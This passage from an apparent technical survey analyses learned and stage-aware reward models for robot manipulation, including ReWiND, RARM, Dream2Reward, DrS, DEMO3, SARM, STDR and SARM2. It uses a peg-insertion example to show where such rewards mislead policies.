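A simpler approach labels frame *t* of a recording with *T* frames as *t*/*T* and trains a network to predict the label. At ten frames a second, frame 80 of a ten-second peg demonstration gets 0.8. The loss is the squared error, summed over frames:

Σ (*R*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ) − *t*/*T*)²

where *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ are the images so far. Recordings of uneven speed give misleading labels, which stage-aware rewards try to correct.

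A network can predict these labels without using any information about the peg. If all five demonstrations last ten seconds, dividing the frame number by 100 gives zero error. A reward learned this way is the "time" candidate from the first section, which gives a peg resting on the rim a score of 1 after ten seconds. More successful demonstrations of similar length would not expose the mistake, because the task advances as time passes in all of them.

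*Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* (2023) describes the same problem in video research. On commonly used datasets, progress predictors could fail to extract useful information from the images, and simple baselines that counted frames beat them. On a synthetic dataset designed for progress prediction, the same predictors used the images and outperformed the baselines. Whether a network learns to count frames therefore depends heavily on its training data.

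### ReWiND: playing demonstrations backwards

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) change the data so that a network can't predict progress accurately just by counting frames. They play a successful video forwards to a random point and then play some frames backwards, so the labels rise and then fall. For the peg, the video might run forwards for 80 frames and backwards for 20. The robot then appears to insert the peg 2 cm and pull it out again, and the label falls from 0.8 to 0.6. A network that counts frames would predict 1 for the last frame and incur a large loss.

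If the video is reversed at frame *i*, the *t*-th frame after the reversal gets the label (*i* − *t*)/*T*. A cup-lifting video reversed just after the grasp looks like a robot dropping the cup, so the method gets something like failed attempts without anybody recording them.

ReWiND's network is a transformer, which needs extra numbers called position embeddings to represent the order of its inputs. With an embedding on every frame, the network could estimate progress from a frame's position rather than from what the frame shows, so Zhang and colleagues add one only to the first frame. The reward also depends on a written instruction, and when a video is paired with the wrong instruction, every frame gets a label of 0.

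The table gives two rank correlations for variants of the model tested on simulated tasks that were absent from its training data. A correlation of 1 means a perfect order. The first measures whether the reward rises with time in successful demonstrations. The second measures whether it ranks failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts correctly.

| Version | Rises with time in successes | Ranks rollouts correctly |
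|---|---|---|
| Full ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| No rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Position marked on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| No extra instructions written by a language model | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| No outside robot data | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| No demonstrations from the test environment | 0.77 | 0.18 |

Marking every frame improved the score on successes but worsened the ranking of rollouts, so testing only on held-out successful recordings would have led to choosing the worse reward. Rewinding clearly helped with rollouts, but removing the extra instructions hurt performance almost as much as removing rewinding. The rollout test was small, with two videos of each kind for each of 17 tasks.

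ReWiND learned from about 356,000 Open X-Embodiment trajectories and 100 demonstrations from the test environment, five for each of 20 tasks. Removing the 100 demonstrations nearly destroyed its ranking of rollouts, while removing the Open X-Embodiment data barely affected it. This is encouraging for someone with five demonstrations of a peg task, although ReWiND also learned from 19 other tasks in the same environment.

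In simulation, policies trained with this reward reached 79% success on eight new tasks, roughly double the rate achieved with the best competing learned reward. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. This gain also relied on a person who watched for success, ended the rollout when it came and triggered a bonus reward. Zhang and colleagues considered setting a threshold on the progress estimate instead, but found that its range varied too much between new tasks.

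A rewound video also contains only states from a successful one, so the model still has to extrapolate to states such as the peg on the rim, tilted in the hole or beside the block. Rewinding always treats moving back as losing progress. This is right for a dropped cup, but it has the same flaw as the table's last column for the wedged peg, and the model now has training examples that reinforce it. Zhang and colleagues note that some rewound videos are physically impossible and argue that these do no harm because the robot will never produce them, but the physically possible ones can do harm if what looks like a failure is sometimes a recovery.

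### Matching whole recordings

A reward can also come from comparing the rollout directly with a recording. One way to do this is optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with the smallest total distance moved. An image network already trained on other pictures converts every frame into a vector, and the distance between two frames is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Optimal transport spreads the pairings between the rollout and the recording so that every frame carries equal weight and the total weighted distance is as small as possible. Each rollout frame's reward is minus its share of that total.

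Standard optimal transport rewards ignore the order of frames. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a rollout that stays put and then moves gets the same total reward as one that moves and comes back, because both contain the same frames. A robot could insert a peg and pull it out again, and score as well as one that waits and then inserts it. The reward for an early step also depends on later steps, so the same action in the same state can receive different rewards in different rollouts.

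Their remedy, TemporalOT, allows each frame of the robot's attempt to match only frames of the demonstration from about the same time. With two demonstrations per task, it raised average success on nine simulated tasks to 61%, from 36% for the best earlier method. But it assumes that the robot moves at about the demonstrator's speed. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case where TemporalOT gives a higher reward to a slow policy that never finishes than to one that completes the task. The paper also shows that dynamic time warping, an older method that stretches one recording to fit another, can give full reward to a robot that stalls partway.

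Their own reward, ORCA, estimates the probability that the robot has passed through all the recorded frames in the right order. If *P*ₜ,ⱼ measures how well the robot matches frame *j* at time *t*, the coverage of the first *j* frames is

*C*ₜ,ⱼ = max(*C*ₜ₋₁,ⱼ, *C*ₜ,ⱼ₋₁ · *P*ₜ,ⱼ)

Taking the maximum lets the robot keep credit for frames it has already covered. The reward at each step is the coverage of all frames but the last, multiplied by how well the robot currently matches the last one. Pulling out a wedged peg therefore doesn't erase earlier coverage, although the match with the last frame still falls as the peg moves away from the goal. On simulated manipulation with mistimed demonstrations, ORCA raised the average return from 0.11 to 0.50 of the expert's. ORCA needed initial training on TemporalOT's reward, because without it policies tended to converge on covering most frames but missing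 a few important ones.

### RARM: reward only for confident new progress

In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one successful recording only to estimate how far a rollout has progressed. Their model compares two five-frame clips and scores how well the motions match. They train it once, on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, to give high scores to pairs of clips from the same part of a video and low scores to pairs from different parts, from different videos, or from the same part with one clip reversed. A reversed clip contains the same images as the original, so the model has to learn the direction of motion to tell them apart.

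For a new task, the method works as follows:

1. Cut the reference recording into overlapping clips, and give each a progress value from 0 to 1 according to its position in time.
2. During a rollout, compare the robot's latest clip with every reference clip and pick the one with the highest score. The robot may pause or move at a different speed, because the best match can be anywhere in the recording.
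3. Accept the match only if its score reaches that reference clip's confidence threshold.
4. If the accepted match has a higher progress value than any before it in this rollout, raise the progress estimate and give a reward of 1. Otherwise leave the estimate unchanged and give 0.

The threshold in step 3 differs from clip to clip because some motions score higher than others. To set it, Yang and colleagues score each clip in the reference recording against every clip in that recording, then subtract 0.5 from the highest score. The clip where the peg enters the hole might have a highest score of 3.0, so the rollout would need 2.5 to match it. A clip of mid-air movement might reach only 1.2, which gives a threshold of 0.7.

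RARM handles the wedged peg differently from the methods above. Its progress estimate rises to 0.8 as the peg goes down. During the withdrawal, the best match falls to 0.6, but the estimate stays at 0.8 and the reward is 0, so the robot is not penalized for backing out. When it reinserts the peg, it gets no second reward for the first 2 cm, and rewards resume once the peg goes deeper. The robot also gets no reward for staying at a high progress value.

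The reward counts how often progress reaches a new maximum, regardless of how far it jumps. A rollout that moves slowly through every reference clip can therefore receive more reward than one that skips half of them. In the simulated experiments, a penalty of 0.5 per step and a bonus of 5 for success counteract this.

The first 0.8 may also be undeserved. The confidence gate can withhold it only if the comparison model detects the tilt. Yang and colleagues say that small contact changes and forces can be too ambiguous for ordinary cameras. They also list cyclic tasks as a weakness, because the same view occurs at several levels of progress. Unscrewing a bulb with repeated grips would be an example.

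In policy training on nine simulated tasks with five runs each, RARM had the best overall success. All methods in the comparison also received the true success signal. A version that rewarded the raw similarity score instead of new progress did worse across the nine tasks. On one long and one short task, performance also fell after removing the gate, making it too strict, replacing the learned comparison between clips with a weaker one, or removing the information about motion order. The gate's strictness matters because unreliable matches produce rewards without a gate, while a very strict one counts only near copies of the recording and makes the reward almost sparse.

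In a further test, they pushed the arm in a random direction partway through simulated tasks. RARM's policies succeeded 95.6% of the time undisturbed and 78.9% after a 10 cm push. The next-best policies, trained with Robometer's reward, went from 48.8% to 34.7%, a larger proportional drop. After a 20 cm push, both fell to about half their undisturbed rates.

The reference demonstration can show a different object, and it doesn't have to show a real robot. On one simulated pulling task, an AI-generated video, made from a picture of the scene and a text instruction, worked about as well as a real recording.

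### How much reward a failure collects

Yang and colleagues also compared the rewards that different models give to a successful and a failed attempt at folding cloth. For every model, they added 1 to the reward whenever the progress estimate reached a new maximum, then divided the failed attempt's total by the successful one's.

| Model | Failure total divided by success total |
|---|---|
| RARM | 0.50 |
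| VIP | 0.82 |
| RoboDopamine | 0.84 |
| Robometer | 0.88 |
| GVL | 0.97 |
| RARM without the confidence gate | about 1.89 |

In this example, GVL, which prompts a general-purpose vision-language model for progress estimates, scored the failure almost as high as the success. Without its gate, RARM scored the failure nearly twice as high.

But the figures come from paired example rollouts and don't show how much the results vary over many attempts. They also use RARM's own reward rule, and the other models' normal rewards might have given different ratios. The ideal ratio isn't zero, because the task has three stages and a failure that completes one of them has made real progress. The total also counts new maxima, so an estimate that fluctuates upwards in small steps scores more than one that reaches the same height in a single jump. A ratio of 1.89 therefore doesn't mean that the ungated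 model judged the failed fold to be nearly twice as complete.

### Dream2Reward: scoring the change

Progress has no clear value after some failures, such as the peg falling on the floor, because no frame of a successful recording corresponds to them. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the robot's latest movement instead of its position. A model trained on successful recordings predicts the next change, and the reward measures how closely the actual change matches the prediction.

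The model receives four recent frames, taken at four frames a second, and a written instruction. It predicts the vector that an image network would produce half a second later if the task were going well. Subtracting the current vector gives the expected change, and the real image half a second later gives the actual change. Two numbers compare them:

- The direction score *a* is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. It is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one.
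- The size score *m* is the smaller length divided by the larger. It is 1 for equal lengths and 0.5 if the robot moved half or twice as far as expected.

The reward is *a* · *m* − 0.3(1 − *m*), limited to the range from −1 to 1. Moving as expected earns 1. Moving in the right direction at half the expected pace earns 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. Standing still earns about −0.3, and moving backwards at full pace earns −1. Unlike a high progress score, this reward drops as soon as a peg gets stuck while the model still predicts that it will descend.

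Zhang, Zeng and colleagues scored 400 real-robot trajectories, 166 of them failures. They measured how well the average reward separated successes from failures using AUC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure. Dream2Reward reached 0.95, Robometer 0.93 and Robo-Dopamine 0.41, which is worse than guessing. However, half of the trajectories were human demonstrations, all successful, and every failure came from a policy, so a model that only distinguished human movement from policy movement would also have done well.

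A separate set of robot recordings gives better evidence that the reward does not simply track elapsed time. The researchers measured the mutual information between reward and elapsed time, which is 0 when the two are independent. It was 0.011 for Dream2Reward, 0.042 for Robo-Dopamine and 0.083 for Robometer. In episodes that people rated as poor, Dream2Reward also gave below-average rewards on 74.5% of steps, compared with 41.3% for Robometer.

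They then used each reward to train policies from a fixed set of real recordings on four tabletop tasks. In 200 trials, the policies succeeded 34.5% of the time with Dream2Reward, 28% with Robometer and 17% with imitation alone. The improvement over imitation is clear, but the lead over Robometer is 13 successes and could be due to chance.

Dream2Reward needs many successful attempts but no failed ones. It is trained on two large collections, one of robot trajectories and one of people handling objects. Five recordings of the peg task would not be enough to train it, so its performance on that task would depend on what it had already learned from others.

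Withdrawing the wedged peg would probably still lower the reward. If the model predicts that the peg will keep descending, pulling it out is movement in the wrong direction. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues show the reward rising again after a missed grasp, but this happens when the robot resumes the predicted motion.

Because each reward covers only half a second of motion, a loop can also, in theory, earn a positive total reward. Suppose the robot lowers the peg for two seconds at the expected pace, then pulls it back up in one second at twice that pace. At four rewards a second, the descent earns about 8. If the model predicts descent throughout, the return earns −0.65 four times, or −2.6. The loop therefore brings the peg back to where it started with a net reward of about 5.4.

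## Stage-aware rewards

People rarely divide their time in the same way in every demonstration, but labelling each frame with *t*/*T*, its position in the recording, assumes that they do. Suppose that in two of the peg recordings the arm takes six seconds to lower the peg to the mouth of the hole and three seconds to push it in. Lining the peg up in between takes one second in recording A, but eleven in recording B because the person hesitates.

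| Moment | *t*/*T* in A (10 s) | *t*/*T* in B (20 s) | Stage-based label in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg reaches the mouth of the hole | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Peg starts to enter | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Peg is halfway in | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Peg is seated | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For eleven seconds of recording B, the cameras show almost the same picture while the label climbs from 0.30 to 0.85. A network that receives one frame at a time can only predict an intermediate value. If it also receives earlier frames, it can reduce its error by raising its estimate while the peg hangs still, but the resulting reward would encourage the robot to wait. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in T-shirt folding, where a fully flattened shirt could get any label from 0.2 to 0.8.

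The last column of the table follows their remedy. A person marks where each stage begins and ends, and the label depends on the average share of the recording that each stage takes up. Lowering takes 60% of A and 30% of B, so its share is 0.45. Lining up gets 0.325 and pushing in gets 0.225. For frame *t* in a stage that runs from frame *s* to frame *e*, the label is

*y*ₜ = *P* + α(*t* − *s*)/(*e* − *s*)

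where α is the average share of the current stage and *P* is the sum of the shares of all earlier stages.

Within a stage, the label still depends on elapsed time. One second after the peg reaches the hole, the label is 0.78 in A and 0.48 in B. Marking the stages limits this disagreement to the width of one stage but doesn't remove it. The hesitation also widens that stage. Lining up takes up almost a third of the scale when it is computed from these two recordings, but would take up only 0.19 if the other three were included and resembled A.

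### What counts as a stage

A stage is a part of a task with its own sub-goal, such as approaching, grasping or inserting. It ends when something in the scene has changed, for example when the tip of the peg is over the hole, whereas a time slice, such as seconds six to eight, ends regardless of what the robot has done.

A stage also differs from a success condition, which is a yes-or-no test of whether the whole task is complete. A stage is one part of the task and ends with a yes-or-no test of whether that part is complete. *WoVR+* (2026), which trains policies in a learned simulation, gives each stage its own completion criterion and, in a four-stage task, its own reward model.

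A stage-aware reward estimates the current stage of the task and the progress within that stage. Misidentifying the stage can shift the reward by several stage widths, while an error in the progress estimate shifts it by at most one. The reward's accuracy therefore depends heavily on where the stage labels come from.

### Stage signals from a simulator

A simulator has exact values for every position and force, so a few lines of code can detect the current stage. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) uses three such signals for opening a cabinet door: the gripper holds the handle, the door is open far enough, and the door has stopped moving. These took seven lines of code, because the simulator already tested for the last one. The handwritten dense reward for the same task had over 100 lines and more than 20 adjustable numbers, and took its designers over a month.

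Using the stage number alone as the reward would leave the robot without guidance inside each stage. DrS fills the gaps with one classifier per stage, which it trains while a policy practises:

1. Give each rollout the number of the highest stage it reached.
2. Train the classifier for stage *k* to separate rollouts that got beyond stage *k* from rollouts that did not.
3. Reward each step with *R* = *k* + ⅓ tanh(*f*ₖ(*s*′)), where *k* is the current stage, *s*′ is the state after the action and *f*ₖ is the output of that stage's classifier.

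The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The reward is therefore between 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1 and between 1.67 and 2.33 in stage 2, so every state in a later stage has a higher reward than any state in an earlier one.

DrS's classifiers resemble the one in GAIL, but they separate successes from failures, whereas GAIL's separates the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Once the policy imitates well, GAIL's classifier can no longer tell the two apart and gives both a probability of about one half, so it is useless for training another policy. Successes and failures stay different however good the policy gets, so DrS's classifiers still hold useful information at the end of training.

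Mu and colleagues tested this by freezing the rewards and training new policies on objects that weren't used to learn them. They learned a pick-and-place reward on 74 objects and reused it on about 1,600 others. They did the same with taps, using 10 to learn the reward and 50 others to test it, and with cabinet doors, using 4 and 6. On all three tasks, the new policies did better than policies trained with the stage number alone, and on pick-and-place and taps they did about as well as policies trained with the handwritten reward.

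The number of stages also mattered when the reward was reused. A pick-and-place reward with two stages instead of three still trained new policies, but more slowly. A single-stage reward failed on the new objects, although the policy trained alongside it had reached a similar success rate to the policy trained alongside the three-stage reward. The exact stage boundaries mattered less. Loosening the test for "object is at the goal" from 2.5 cm to 5 or 10 cm barely changed how fast the policies learned.

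DrS used 100 demonstrations for pick-and-place, 100 for taps and 200 for cabinet doors, all generated by a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. It can also run without demonstrations, but it always needs stage signals, including for each new object. Mu and colleagues suggest that a real robot could get these signals from touch sensors, joint positions or image recognition. If the block never moves, joint positions would show whether the peg's tip is over the hole. It is harder to observe whether the tip has entered the hole, and DrS assumes this signal is available.

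### Learning the reward, the policy and a world model together

*Multi-Stage Manipulation with Demonstration-Augmented Reward, Policy, and World Model Learning* (López Escoriza, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) presents DEMO3, a method that keeps almost the same reward formula. DEMO3 also takes its stage signals from the simulator, but it works from camera images and the robot's joint readings. The robot learns a world model, a network that predicts how a compressed description of the scene will change after an action, and uses it to compare possible action sequences before moving. The stage classifiers take this compressed description as input.

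DEMO3 labels each state with the highest stage the rollout reaches from then on. Suppose the robot lines up the peg, knocks it away and never lines it up again. DrS would treat the whole rollout as a positive example for leaving the approach stage, but DEMO3 would count the states after the knock as negative.

The demonstrations train the classifiers and, through behaviour cloning, an initial policy. This policy chooses most of the actions early in practice, and planning with the world model gradually replaces it. Demonstrations also make up about half of each training batch at the start.

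The table compares final success rates in simulation, averaged over five training runs per task.

| Tasks | Stages | Demonstrations per task | DEMO3 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ManiSkill tabletop tasks, including peg insertion | 3 | 5–100 | 76% | 34% |
| 5 Meta-World tasks | 2 | 5 | 78% | 71% |
| 2 ManiSkill humanoid tasks | 3 | 5 | 92% | 42% |
| 4 Robosuite tasks | 1 | 5–25 | 88% | 91% |

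DEMO3 has its largest leads on the three-stage tasks and no lead on the single-stage ones. Stage-aware rewards would produce this pattern, but the four groups of tasks also differ in robots, difficulty and practice time. López Escoriza and colleagues say that DEMO3 was the only method they tested that consistently solved highly randomized tasks with fewer than ten demonstrations and under half a million steps. At the peg robot's five commands a second, half a million steps would take about 28 hours, not counting resets.

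Classifiers trained during practice learn from the policy's latest failures, unlike frozen ones, but the same state can then earn a different reward from one hour to the next. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration and Stable Planning for Sparse-Reward Manipulation from Limited Demonstrations* calls this a moving-target problem and argues that it worsens the harm from a world model's poor predictions in unfamiliar states. The stage signal limits how much the reward can shift, because the learned part of DEMO3's reward can add or subtract at most a third of a stage.

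### Stage labels from people

SARM needs no simulator, because people mark the stages in recordings from a real robot. For T-shirt folding, annotators divided 500 recordings into five stages (grab, move to the centre, flatten, fold, put in the corner) and another 200 into eight finer ones. Chen, Yu and colleagues discarded recordings that lacked any stage or contained serious mistakes, and held back a tenth of the rest for testing.

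One network predicts the stage from the first image of the episode and eight later ones, taken a second apart. A second network takes the same images and the predicted stage, and estimates progress within the stage. The stage-share formula combines the predicted stage and the progress estimate into a number from 0 to 1. Training also includes rewound frames, as in ReWiND.

SARM was tested on 36 real attempts by robot policies, with 12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures. It classified 35 correctly, compared with 27 for a ReWiND model trained on the same recordings. In one failed attempt, the robot crumpled a nearly folded shirt and then placed it in the corner. ReWiND gave the final state a high score, while SARM's estimate reflected the failure.

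A version of SARM trained only on the 200 finely divided recordings sorted just 20 of the 36 attempts correctly, which Chen, Yu and colleagues attribute to the smaller and less varied data. A version without rewound frames sorted 30 correctly, even though its error on held-out demonstrations was slightly lower than the full model's. As with ReWiND, testing only on successful recordings would have made the worse model look better.

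### Using progress to weight demonstrations

Chen, Yu and colleagues used SARM mainly to improve behaviour cloning. Large collections of demonstrations contain fumbling as well as skill, and ordinary cloning copies both. Their method, reward-aligned behaviour cloning, measures how much the progress estimate rises over the next 25 actions, a little under a second:

- If progress rises by more than 0.01, the actions get a weight of 1. At this pace the whole task would take about a minute and a half.
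- If progress falls, they get a weight of 0.
- For anything in between, the weight is (*r* − μ + 2σ)/4σ, limited to the range from 0 to 1, where *r* is the rise, μ is the average rise and σ is the standard deviation.

An average stretch of recording gets a weight of 0.5 if its rise is below 0.01. The policy still learns by imitation, but actions with a higher weight count more.

Here the reward model only scores recordings made by people, and the robot never explores by trying actions to find out what reward they bring. The model's errors can waste good data or keep bad data, but the policy cannot search for states that the model overrates. Good results are therefore weak evidence that the same reward would remain reliable during reinforcement learning.

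All the policies in the comparison started from π0, a general robot policy pretrained on other data. The table shows successes after 40,000 training steps.

| Training | Folding a flattened T-shirt | Folding a crumpled T-shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, all 200 hours | 1 of 12 (8%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Plain cloning, recordings under two minutes (20 hours) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Weights from ReWiND | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
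| Weights from SARM | 10 of 12 (83%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

The main comparison, 83% and 67% against 8% and 0%, overstates how much the reward mattered for the flattened shirt. Dropping the slow recordings achieved 58%, and with twelve trials the remaining gap could be chance. The crumpled shirt gives stronger evidence for the reward, since filtering by duration didn't help at all. A robot has to flatten a crumpled shirt before folding it, and a recording's total length doesn't show which moments of the flattening went well.

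These results do not show learning from few demonstrations, because training used about 700 annotated recordings for the reward and 200 hours of data for the policy. Chen, Yu and colleagues also tried SARM's reward in reinforcement learning and report an improvement, but the task was to pick up a cube in simulation, and they used 300 demonstrations, 100 of them annotated.

### Stage labels from a vision-language model

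In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use Qwen3, a vision-language model that takes images and text as input, to mark the stages in recordings. Their method, STDR, uses 30 demonstrations per task, which a person could mark in an afternoon. It sends the model a description of the task and evenly spaced frames, prompts it for the first and last frame of each stage, and repeats the request if the stages leave gaps or come out of order. The number of stages, *K*, is a typical value across recordings, such as the most common one.

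The vision-language model has no role once practice begins. By then, one smaller network has learned to predict the current stage *k*, counted from 0, from a short run of frames. Another predicts the progress *p* within that stage, from 0 to 1. The reward is

*R* = *k*/*K* + *p*/*K*

until the task succeeds, when it becomes 1. If the peg task has three stages, a peg halfway into the hole is in stage *k* = 2 with *p* = 0.5 and earns 0.83. All stages have the same width, so one person's hesitation cannot widen a stage. The label for *p* is still the frame's position within the stage, however, so a pause distorts it as before.

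STDR has two gates for out-of-distribution states, and they work differently:

- **Stage gate.** A further network learns to compress frames and reconstruct them. It reconstructs unfamiliar frames badly, and if the error passes a threshold, the stage goes back to 0. Its training includes five short rollouts of random movement per task as negative examples.
- **Progress gate.** STDR measures the distance *d* between the current image features and those of the demonstrations, allowing for how much the demonstrations vary. It then mixes the network's progress estimate with the progress of the most similar recorded frames. If *d* passes a threshold, *p* becomes 0.

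The mixture is *g* · *p*(network) + (1 − *g*) · *p*(similar frames), with *g* = σ(−κ*d*), where σ is the sigmoid function and κ is a positive constant. Yang, Chen and colleagues explain that the network's estimate dominates when the robot is close to the demonstrations. But the distance *d* is never negative, so *g* is at most 0.5, and the similar frames always get at least as much weight as the network's estimate. Either the published formula omits a step or the reward depends more on similar frames than they describe.

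In the peg task, the gates would probably detect an arm that had swung off to one side and set the reward to zero. They are less likely to detect a peg resting on the rim 2 mm off centre, because it looks almost exactly like a peg about to go in. They could also set the reward to zero when the robot correctly pulls a tilted peg out of the hole, if no demonstration shows that recovery and the image is therefore unfamiliar.

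Yang, Chen and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 14 simulated tasks. On three tasks with cubes, STDR's policies succeeded in 96% of trials at pulling, 94% at pushing and 63% at picking up. Policies trained with a handwritten reward that used exact positions succeeded in 96%, 93% and 96%. Diffusion Policy, an imitation method that learned from the same 30 demonstrations, reached 12%, 13% and 6%. Unlike STDR's policies, it had no practice on the tasks, so the gap doesn't show that STDR makes better use of the demonstrations.

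They trained the model on ten successful videos from a real arm and used it to score five more, along with several failures. The scores rose steadily in the successes and stayed low in the failures. They did not train a policy on the real arm, so the experiment did not test how the model scores the states such a policy might have found.

### Stage leakage

To find out which parts of STDR matter, Yang, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained four policies for each version. They present the results as learning curves.

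| Version | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stage only (*k*/*K*) | Opening a window, pressing a button | Later and less consistent learning, though success on the window eventually got high |
| Progress only, over the whole task | Opening a window, pressing a button | Lower final success |
| No grasp check | Picking and placing, pushing a coffee cup | The robot moved on before it had a secure grasp |

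The stage-only result makes sense, since the robot gets no guidance between stages. They suggest that the policy in the progress-only version had trouble keeping the steps of a long task in order. But opening a window and pressing a button are short tasks, so less accurate progress estimates seem at least as plausible an explanation. No version removed only the out-of-distribution gates, so their contribution is unknown.

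The grasp check is a small network that predicts from the image whether the gripper holds the object securely. STDR uses it only in tasks that involve grasping, and the stage cannot advance past grasping until the check is positive. Yang, Chen and colleagues observed that without the check, the reward moved on to the next stage before the robot had finished the current one, which they call stage leakage. Their robots often travelled to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way.

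Suppose a pick-and-place task has four stages: approach, grasp, move and place. A gripper that closes beside the object and misses it should earn no more than 0.5. If the stage network mistakes this for the start of the move stage, the robot earns at least 0.5, and it can earn up to 0.75 by moving the empty gripper towards the target. This mistake is easy to make because the gripper holds the object on its way to the target in all thirty demonstrations, so the gripper's position is enough to predict the stage.

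Leakage is a false positive, and dividing the reward into stages increases its effect. A small error in a smooth progress estimate changes the reward slightly, but advancing a stage too early can add 1/*K* or more to the reward at every step for as long as the robot looks as if it has reached the later stage.

For the peg task, the designer would need to check the insertion itself. A robot that lowers the peg beside the block still has a secure grasp, so it would pass STDR's grasp check, and from some camera angles the peg would seem to be in the hole. Yang, Chen and colleagues note that their reward uses only images, and they suggest adding touch and the robot's joint readings.

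### One set of stages for many tasks

DrS, DEMO3, SARM and STDR all need a new set of stages for each kind of task. In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replace these with 21 basic actions that occur in many tasks, such as picking, placing, inserting, folding, wiping and pressing. They say these actions account for more than 90% of the time in a collection of 100 tasks. They trained their stage network to recognize the actions using 66 hours of annotated recordings, about three hours for each action and three for everything else.

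A second network estimates how close the task is to completion. It contains ten small sub-networks and activates two at a time, based partly on the recognized action. This lets it process folding differently from wiping without a separate model for each.

The training target for this estimate is −(*T* − *t*)/*T*, the negative of the fraction of the recording that remains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues say they chose it because it was easier to adapt to rollouts of varying length. If *T* is the length of the recording, the target equals *t*/*T* − 1, the old label minus one. Recording B would therefore still have nearly identical images with labels that differ by 0.55. SARM2 uses stages to help interpret the images, not to correct the labels as SARM does.

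The stages still reduced the error on held-out demonstrations of ten tasks. The mean squared error was 0.020 for SARM2, 0.034 without the stage network and 0.036 for a ReWiND model trained on the same tasks. SARM2's error was therefore 44% lower than ReWiND's over all ten tasks, and it was 77% lower on the five more familiar ones. Only the second figure is close to the 80% reduction over the strongest baselines that the paper's summary claims.

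The reward is part of a training loop called SPIRAL, which works as follows:

1. Clone a first policy from demonstrations, starting from a pre-trained general policy. There were 670 recordings for folding shorts and 530 for cleaning a whiteboard.
2. Let that policy make 50 to 100 attempts, have people annotate them once, and adapt the reward model to them.
3. Score the original demonstrations with the reward model and improve the policy on them by reinforcement learning, without any practice.
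4. Let the robot make about 100 new attempts, score them with the adapted reward model and update the policy. Repeat this step.

The updates keep the original policy unchanged and train a small correction to its actions, with a penalty for large corrections. They combine SARM2's dense reward with a sparse reward for the whole attempt.

| Training | Flat shorts | Crumpled shorts | Whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
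| Plain cloning | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 20 |
| SARM2 reward on demonstrations only | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| Then three rounds with a sparse reward | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Then three rounds with adapted Robometer | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| Then three rounds with SARM2 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

SARM2 leads the sparse reward by at least five successes in every column, and chance would rarely produce three leads that large. Its leads over Robometer are smaller, and none would be convincing alone, but SARM2 is ahead in every column. Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that the sparse reward made the policy worse on crumpled shorts because one signal at the end of a long attempt can't show which actions helped. They may be right, but their evidence is only a drop from four successes to two.

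These results test the reward model more strongly than those from weighted cloning, because the policy gathered new experience that the model had to score. However, the penalty on large corrections limited how far the policy could deviate, and people had already labelled some of its typical failures. People still had to reset the scene between attempts.

### Stages that repeat or change order

A reward such as *k*/*K* assumes that stages happen once each, in a fixed order. Yang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that STDR suits tasks with a consistent order and adapts poorly when the order can vary. If a robot has to put a plate and a glass on a table, and all the demonstrations start with the plate, a robot that starts with the glass may appear to have either skipped ahead or made no progress. Counting completed sub-goals in any order would solve this, but it would need a reliable test for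 each sub-goal. It would also be wrong for the peg task, because the robot has to line up the peg before it can push it in.

SARM's second task, unloading dishes from a rack, has both problems. The robot repeats the same actions for each dish, up to eight times in the longer recordings, and only sometimes passes a dish from one arm to the other. SARM sorted 30 of 36 real attempts correctly, and ReWiND sorted 28. On the T-shirt task, where the order is fixed, SARM sorted 35 correctly and ReWiND 27. Stages seem to help less when their order varies, though two tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

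Repeated actions are hard to number as stages because the same action can occur at any point in the task. If picking up is stage 0 and putting down is stage 1, the reward drops each time the robot reaches for another dish, so the robot would do better to keep putting down the first one. Numbering the stages separately for each dish avoids the drop but fixes the number of dishes in advance. SARM2 does not number stages. It treats "pick" as the same action for every plate, and its completion estimate can depend on how many plates are still in view. Its test set includes clearing plates, pulling out plugs and repeated sweeping, but Chen, Zheng and colleagues report errors only for groups of five tasks, so it is unclear how well the method handles repeated actions.

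The wedged peg also requires repeating a stage, because the robot has to go back from inserting to lining up. In the previous section, progress along a demonstration fell from 0.8 to 0.6 when the robot pulled the peg from 2 cm deep to 1 cm above the block. With three stages, STDR's formula also gives the wedged peg 0.8 (*k* = 2 and *p* = 0.4), but it gives the withdrawn peg only 0.3, because that peg is back in the approach stage with *p* = 0.9. The score now drops by 0.5 instead of 0.2, so dividing the task into stages discourages the correct action more strongly than plain progress did.

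Suppose the retry takes 40 steps at an average reward of 0.5. The robot loses 12 points compared with leaving the peg wedged, and it gains only 0.2 per step once the peg is seated. To make up the loss, it would need to collect the reward for a seated peg for 60 steps, or twelve seconds, which it can't do if the rollout ends as soon as the task succeeds.

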